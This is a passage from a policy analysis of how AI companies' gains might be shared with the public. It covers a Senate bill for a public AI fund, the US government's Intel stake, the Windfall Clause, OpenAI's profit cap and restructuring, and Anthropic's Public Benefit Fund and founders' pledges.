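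This insurance works only if the companies in the fund keep the gains. If competition forces their prices down, workers could lose their jobs while the gains go to customers or to the companies that use AI. The insurance also fails if the investment boom ends badly. According to the same survey, disappointing returns on AI spending could increase the risk of a recession, in which people would lose their jobs just as the payments shrank.

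A reasonable compromise would be to sell some of the shares each year on a published schedule and invest the proceeds in a broad range of other shares, as Norway does with its oil income. The public would keep a large part of the gain if AI did well, and would have other assets if it did not. The bill contains no such schedule, and one of its main aims is to keep the shares' voting rights.

### The Intel stake

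The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel gives some evidence of how it behaves as a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. It funded the $8.9 billion purchase with grants that it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. According to Intel's announcement, the government also gave up its right to share in profits from an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

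The investment has done very well so far, but its value has swung widely. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the shares at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. In July, President Trump told CNBC that the government had made "60 or $70 billion". By November the gain on paper was about $15.5 billion, or $46 for each American. Nobody has received any of it, because the government has not sold the shares and Intel has paid no dividend since 2024.

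The government has no published rule for when to sell its Intel stake or how to use the proceeds. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund within 90 days, but by June 2026 it was still only a plan, according to *Wind of change*, a commentary on government stakes in technology companies. If OpenAI gave the government 5% of its shares tomorrow, there would probably be no fund to hold them and no published rule for selling them or using the proceeds.

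Government stakes can also lose money. The US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis and lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares (Fortune, 2025). It accepted the risk of a loss to save jobs, so the rescue is not a fair test of a fund that aims to make money. It does show that governments can hold shares for reasons other than profit.

#### Signs of favouritism

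Intel's board had doubts about the deal. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents from an Intel shareholder's lawsuit. Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and suggested it consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, such as the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December.

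Fortune reported that, while the deal was still under discussion, some analysts worried that other companies would buy from Intel to please the president. Something close to this may have happened with Apple. eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, during talks about tariffs, Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, encouraged Apple's chief executive to have Intel make some of its chips. Apple eventually obtained an exemption from the tariffs. Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026) reports that Intel's shares rose 11% in a day after Trump announced in June 2026 that Intel would supply Apple. The rise increased the value of the government's stake by billions of dollars.

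This is a warning sign but not proof of favouritism. Chips were scarce, so Apple had ordinary reasons to want another supplier, and Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* shows that the agreement did not come from a single phone call. The government had also wanted Intel to succeed long before it owned shares in the company, because it wants advanced chips made in the United States. But a competing chipmaker could reasonably wonder whether the president was helping Intel win business.

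### Owning and regulating the same companies

A government that owns AI shares loses money when strict regulation lowers their value. Suppose a new safety rule reduces the value of AI companies by 10%. A $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and if the fall lasted, everyone's yearly payment would drop by about $100. If the fund held only a 5% stake in one $1 trillion company, the payment would fall by less than a dollar. The conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake and with the share of the payout that goes directly to voters.

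Even a small stake could influence a president who likes to announce gains. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of 2% of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, and notes that owning it would give the government a reason to help the company grow. Prospect suggests that Sam Altman may see 5% of OpenAI as a small concession in exchange for protection from strict regulation, or for a ban on Chinese competitors' models.

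Taxes create some of the same conflict. Prospect cites Norway, which taxes oil companies heavily and still issues new drilling licences in the Arctic, as a state that has become reluctant to harm its source of income. A government that relied on a token tax would also want people to use more tokens. Shares make the problem more visible, because share prices react on the day a minister proposes a rule, while revenue from a profits tax falls later and for reasons that are harder to identify.

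A government that owned half of a developer would also find it hard to let the company fail. S. 4825 bars the fund from rescuing AI companies, but Congress could rescue them with other money, and the public would demand that it protect their payments. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for chip investments in November 2025 and then withdrew it, according to *Wind of change*.

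### Voting shares or passive holdings

Supporters of voting shares see the fund mainly as a way to give the public a say over a technology that could change most people's lives, rather than as a source of money. They think regulators will always know less than directors, who can see a company's plans before it carries them out. Public votes would also matter if AI companies became so powerful that Congress struggled to pass laws against their wishes.

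S. 4825 includes some protections against abuse of those votes. Commissioners could not own AI shares or join an AI company for five years after leaving, and no more than four could belong to one party. But the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four of the seven seats, and the Speaker of the House the lists for the other three. One party often controls both chambers, as Democrats will from January. Only one seat would be reserved for someone with experience running a large fund.

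The American Action Forum objects that one owner would have directors on the boards of competing companies, all with the same official goals. American antitrust law generally forbids one person to serve as a director of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill bars the commission from coordinating rivals, but coordination is hard to prove when every public director is supposed to pursue the same goals. If they all voted to delay a risky model, a competition lawyer might consider it collusion even if the public welcomed the delay.

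The case for passive holdings rests on separating the money from politics. Canada's pension fund invests more than C$700 billion, and its board, not ministers, chooses the managers and the investments. Changing its governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. According to the Hoover Institution, American politicians debated in the 1930s whether Social Security should buy company shares. Critics such as Senator Arthur Vandenberg feared that share purchases would give Washington too much power over business, and Congress limited the programme to government bonds.

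The United States already has a large public investment plan that owns shares without controlling companies. The Thrift Savings Plan, which provides retirement savings for federal workers, holds about $1 trillion, mostly in funds that follow market indexes. By law, the board that runs it cannot vote the shares, so outside managers do. The plan has avoided most of the political disputes that an AI fund would face, but it owns only a small part of many companies, and its money clearly belongs to individual workers.

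Passive ownership would not have prevented the Apple episode. The government has no seat on Intel's board and generally has to vote as the board recommends, but Trump could still help Intel because he controls tariffs and has the attention of other chief executives. A passive fund would keep politics out of the boardroom, but stopping a president from using his office to help companies that the government partly owns would require separate rules, such as a duty to publish officials' contacts with those companies' customers.

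Intel's voting terms would also work badly for a larger stake. A promise to vote with the board has little effect at 9.9%, but at 50% other shareholders would find it almost impossible to remove a bad chief executive, because half the votes would always support the existing board. A passive fund of that size would need shares without votes, or a rule that it must cast its votes in the same proportions as everyone else, so that if 70% of the private votes went against a merger, 70% of the public's votes would too.

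## How far companies' own promises to share can be relied on

A company's promise to share its profits is reliable only to the extent that someone outside the company can enforce it, and nobody outside can enforce most of the promises AI companies have made. The firmest commitment is the OpenAI Foundation's shareholding, because the foundation is a charity and state attorneys general can take it to court. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund holds shares worth about $70 billion at the price in the company's November listing, but Anthropic owns the fund. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, the only promise aimed at enormous profits that a developer has adopted, lasted six years and ended before it paid out anything.

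| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | If the company is sold | If it goes bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall Clause | The recipient named in the contract | Company and recipient together | May not follow the models to a new owner | Recipient joins the unsecured creditors |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit and attorneys general | The nonprofit's board, unless an attorney general objected | Never tested | Never tested |
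| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The foundation and attorneys general | The foundation's board, under the same supervision | Foundation gets its part of the price | Shares probably worthless |
| Anthropic's fund | Nobody outside Anthropic, so far | Anthropic's board | Buyer gets the fund too | Shares probably worthless |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Probably nobody | Each founder | Founders get the money and still owe the gift | Shares probably worthless |
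| OpenAI's 5% offer | Nobody until there is a contract | OpenAI | Depends on the contract | Shares probably worthless |

### The Windfall Clause

A company would sign the Windfall Clause before knowing whether it would ever become enormously profitable. In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues tied the payments to the size of the world economy and gave an example schedule. The middle column below applies that schedule to a world economy of about $120 trillion a year, roughly today's size.

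| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% |

The bands work like income tax bands. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $800 billion, or about $171 billion, which is 8.5% of its profit.

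Very few companies would owe anything. If Nvidia kept earning the $36 billion a quarter it made in late 2025, it would pay about $240 million a year. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If investors pay 30 times a company's yearly profit, $50 billion a year would justify that price, and that is below the clause's first threshold. The clause therefore covers a future of extreme profits, and a government that wants a share of ordinary large profits needs another policy.

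#### Whether directors may sign it

Directors generally have to run a company for its shareholders, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they could promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars without breaching that duty. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allows companies to make gifts for the public welfare, and its courts rarely second-guess a business decision that informed directors made in good faith. The promise also brings the company benefits such as goodwill with governments and an advantage in recruiting staff who worry about AI.

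A company's promise to share its profits is most open to legal challenge when the promised gifts are large. In 1969 a Delaware court upheld a company's gift of shares worth about $528,000 to a charitable foundation, but it required gifts to be reasonable and used the federal limit on tax-deductible donations as a guide. That limit has since risen from 5% to 10% of income. Under the example schedule, a company earning $2 trillion would give away less than 10%, but one earning $5 trillion would give away about 15%.

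The best reply is that a court should judge the decision as of the day the directors made it, when the windfall was unlikely and the promise cost little. The argument is also stronger now than in 2020, because both OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its listing, says that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the company's stated public purpose.

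#### Whether a court could make the company pay

A developer could sign a profit-sharing clause, become one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and then refuse to pay. A court could order it to pay, but the clause only matters when the company is rich enough to fight the order for years or to move its assets beyond the court's reach.

This objection applies to taxes too, because a company that could ignore a court order could also ignore a tax bill. Even a very powerful developer would probably need data centres, bank accounts and staff in countries with working courts. But a government can audit the company, seize its property and prosecute its managers, whereas a private recipient such as a charity would have to sue.

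Companies are more likely to evade a promise quietly than to defy it openly. Because the clause depends on profit, paying fees to a foreign affiliate would defeat it, just as it would defeat the rent tax, unless the contract counted the whole group's profits. If a struggling developer sold its models and contracts to a larger company, the promise could stay with the original company, which would have almost nothing left to share. The contract would have to forbid such a sale unless the buyer took on the promise.

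The contract also needs a recipient who wants to enforce it. A public announcement gives nobody a clear right to sue, and if the developers sign only with one another, they can release one another later. An independent trust with its own money for lawyers would be a better recipient.

A company could avoid much of the enforcement problem by starting with special shares that pay nothing until profits pass the threshold. If it handed these over at the outset, the recipient would already own its claim when the windfall arrived. No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause in any form.

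### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closest to adopting the idea. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

The cap proved easy to loosen. In 2023 The Economist reported that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that pace, a limit of 100 times the investment would grow to about 620 times after ten years. The public, which was supposed to benefit from returns above the cap, had no say.

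OpenAI removed the cap altogether in October 2025, when its for-profit company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The rest went to Microsoft, other investors and staff.

Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps added up to $1 trillion.

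| Total available to owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500bn | Nothing | $130bn |
| $1.35tn | $350bn | $351bn |
| $10tn | $9tn | $2.6tn |

The foundation does better with shares unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. In the last row it ends up $6.4 trillion worse off, though its right to extra shares would recover a little of that. So the restructuring gave the foundation money it is much more likely to receive, but took away most of its claim on a very large windfall.

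#### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI could not make this change alone. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of Delaware and California both had power to object, since OpenAI has its legal home in one and its headquarters in the other. They let the plan go ahead on conditions:

- The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
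- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give notice before significant changes to its governance.

Most of these conditions protect control and safety, and none kept the profit cap. Still, the attorneys general could bargain only because a charity held the original claim, and OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control.

Private lawsuits have achieved less. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion and remove Sam Altman. In May 2026 a judge dismissed the case after the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so it did not settle whether OpenAI had been entitled to change its promise.

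OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock since the restructuring, so the foundation's percentage has probably fallen even though its shares are worth more. The foundation's directors decide how to spend its money. Their first commitment was $25 billion for health research and for protecting society from the risks of AI. Both are public purposes, but neither pays people who lose their jobs.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

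Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its listing. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value.

Eight days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement and reported that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two documents and finds no mention of a stockholder vote in the registration statement. Private companies often collect shareholders' consent in writing, so a vote could have taken place without publicity, but Token Runner could not confirm that one did.

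#### What the fund owns and who owns the fund

The fund is a limited liability company owned solely by Anthropic. In the filing, which Token Runner quotes, Anthropic treats the fund's shares as legally outstanding but leaves them out of the share count in its accounts. This makes economic sense because, while the fund holds the shares, Anthropic in effect owns a piece of itself, and its other shareholders have given up nothing. They bear the cost only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

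Anthropic's board decides who receives the fund's money until the company approves a governance structure for the fund. If the fund sells shares, the cash still belongs to a subsidiary of Anthropic, and a later board could probably close the fund and take the cash back.

If Anthropic were sold, the buyer would control the fund. Merger agreements also often cancel shares held by a company's own subsidiaries without payment. In a bankruptcy, creditors could claim the fund along with Anthropic's other assets, although the fund's shares would probably have little value by then.

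Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so a worker who expected a payment but owned no stock could not bring the case. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least $2 million of stock, or 2% of the company if that is less.

#### The extra shares

The formula for the extra shares is more precise than the announcement suggested. The first milestone is a share price 50% above the listing price, and each later one is 50% above the last. To meet a milestone, the share price has to close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and average above it over the last ten days, so a short spike doesn't count.

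Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives the listing price as $83 and the closing price on 20 November as $88.91. Based on the listing price, the first three milestones are about $124.50, $187 and $280. If the board added the full amount each time, the fund's stake would rise to roughly 7%, 9% and 11%. Each addition would be worth about 6% of the increase in Anthropic's value since the previous milestone. This is a little like the Windfall Clause's rising schedule, but it starts much lower.

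But the board "may, in its discretion" add these shares, and nobody would have grounds to complain if it didn't. There is also no sign that Anthropic will add to the fund when it issues shares for other reasons. According to Zinner, Anthropic and some existing holders sold nearly $120 billion of stock around the listing, all but about $2 billion of it newly issued. If it all sold at $83 a share, the fund's original 5% stake has already fallen to about 4.5%. S. 4825, the Sanders bill, would have given the government matching shares in the same sale.

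#### Who sits on the board

The best safeguard at present is the way Anthropic chooses its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three. Because the trust elects the majority, the founders can't empty the fund simply by outvoting other shareholders.

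The safeguard has limits because existing trustees choose new ones and the public has no part in the choice. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If the founders changed their views, or enough of them left, the fund's future would depend on people who are not yet known.

#### The reasons for this design

Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it can switch between forms of giving. It might make large donations to existing nonprofits or send money directly to "specific populations", for example workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company structure does make direct payments easier, because an American charity has to serve charitable purposes such as relieving need and would struggle to send the same payment to every worker in an industry regardless of income.

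Anthropic also contrasts the extra shares with the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives. It has promised that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, although Token Runner notes that this promise appears in the announcement but not in the filing.

Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it was hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract". He wants the fund to support effective existing nonprofits, and he warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who assumed their business skills would make them good at philanthropy. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the pledge came just before a record listing and amid growing public hostility to AI.

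Anthropic could keep the fund flexible without owning it by giving the shares to an independent trust that was free to pay nonprofits or individuals. The trustees could sue if Anthropic interfered. The filing already allows a transfer to a third party. Anthropic has said it will publish how the fund will be governed in the coming months, and the most important detail is whether it will give up the shares permanently.

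### The founders' pledges

Anthropic says that "roughly 20%" of its shares will go to the public good, but only 5 percentage points of that will go to its new public benefit fund. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the rest comes from the founders' pledges and from a scheme in which the company matches shares that employees promise to charity. About half the staff take part.

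The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price. That is about 7.5% of the company, so the employees' gifts and the company's matching shares would have to make up a similar amount.

Nobody has published a contract that would let a recipient enforce the founders' pledges. A founder who changed their mind, divorced or died without a will that honored the pledge might give less. Shares already transferred to a charity are much safer, because the donor can't take them back. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so there will soon be evidence of how many keep their promises.

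Pollard reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the donations their owners intend to make. Spread over the US population, that would be about $109 a person. But the donors choose the causes, and nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are among those hoping for money. The philosopher Peter Singer, who has influenced many technology donors, sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. A dollar may well do more good reducing extreme poverty than it would in the United States, but these gifts would not replace an American worker's lost wages.

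### OpenAI's offer of shares

Under OpenAI's offer to the US government, the public would receive money through the state instead of through donors. Reported terms vary, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% of the company, donated to a public wealth fund that would share the returns with citizens. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion and pay each American only about $7 a year.

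The plan may also depend on OpenAI's rivals. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman's idea is for each leading AI company to hand over 5%. This would raise far more money than OpenAI's share alone, but it gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

Some of the gift would come from the OpenAI Foundation. If the company issued new shares to the government, every existing holder's stake would shrink by a twentieth. A 26% stake would fall to 24.7%, a loss of $13 billion at a $1 trillion valuation. About a quarter of the $50 billion gift would therefore move from one public purpose to another, which would give the attorneys general reason to examine it.

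#### Where the talks stand

OpenAI had been discussing a government stake with White House officials for more than a year when the 5% figure came out, according to Free Press Journal. Chen (2026) reported on 6 June, in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, that the two sides had not settled the details. The talks were still at an early stage by 2 July, according to The Irish Times. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* cites a Financial Times report that Altman was discussing the stake with President Trump.

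Despite Trump's enthusiasm for the Intel stake, neither the administration nor OpenAI had announced an agreement by early December 2026. No public document sets the size of a stake in OpenAI, who would hold it or what OpenAI would get in return. Prospect's suggestions about what Altman wants are guesses, not reported terms.

### A first step or a way to head off a tax

The dates fit both explanations. On 1 June 2026, Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of each large AI company, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and news of OpenAI's talks came five days later. Anthropic announced its fund two months after Greg Casar introduced his token tax and two weeks before the midterm elections. But OpenAI's talks had begun long before either bill, and Anthropic says its founders made their pledges when they started the company.

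Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and gives away $50 billion of shares to avoid a tax. The Sanders bill would cost its owners $500 billion, so the gift would roughly break even if it cut the bill's chance of becoming law by ten percentage points. That chance is probably already below 10%, so the gift would not be worth its cost as protection against this bill alone.

The gift would also be a poor way for OpenAI to protect itself from the Casar bill. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, a 3% charge would cost about $1.2 billion a year. If revenue never grew and investors wanted a 10% return, avoiding that charge forever would be worth about $12 billion. OpenAI would need to expect more than four times its present revenue before a $50 billion gift made sense. The White House also can't promise that a later Congress won't pass a tax. It could offer a veto until January 2029. It could also offer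 favourable treatment on regulation, chips or government contracts, which may be worth more to OpenAI than avoiding either bill.

Anthropic's case is different because its fund gives the government nothing. Dario Amodei has also called for a levy on model revenue. A company that only wanted to avoid tax would be unlikely to propose a levy, although Anthropic might be able to pass the cost on to customers if its rivals also had to pay.

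The companies may sincerely want to share their gains but prefer to decide how. Their promises could still weaken support for a tax. Italy's banks avoided the country's windfall tax by adding to reserves that they still owned, and Anthropic likewise still owns its fund.

Congress could give developers a credit against a future rent tax for shares they have irrevocably transferred to a public fund or an independent trust. If Anthropic permanently transferred $10 billion of shares, it would owe $10 billion less when the tax came due. Shares held by one of its own subsidiaries would earn no credit.
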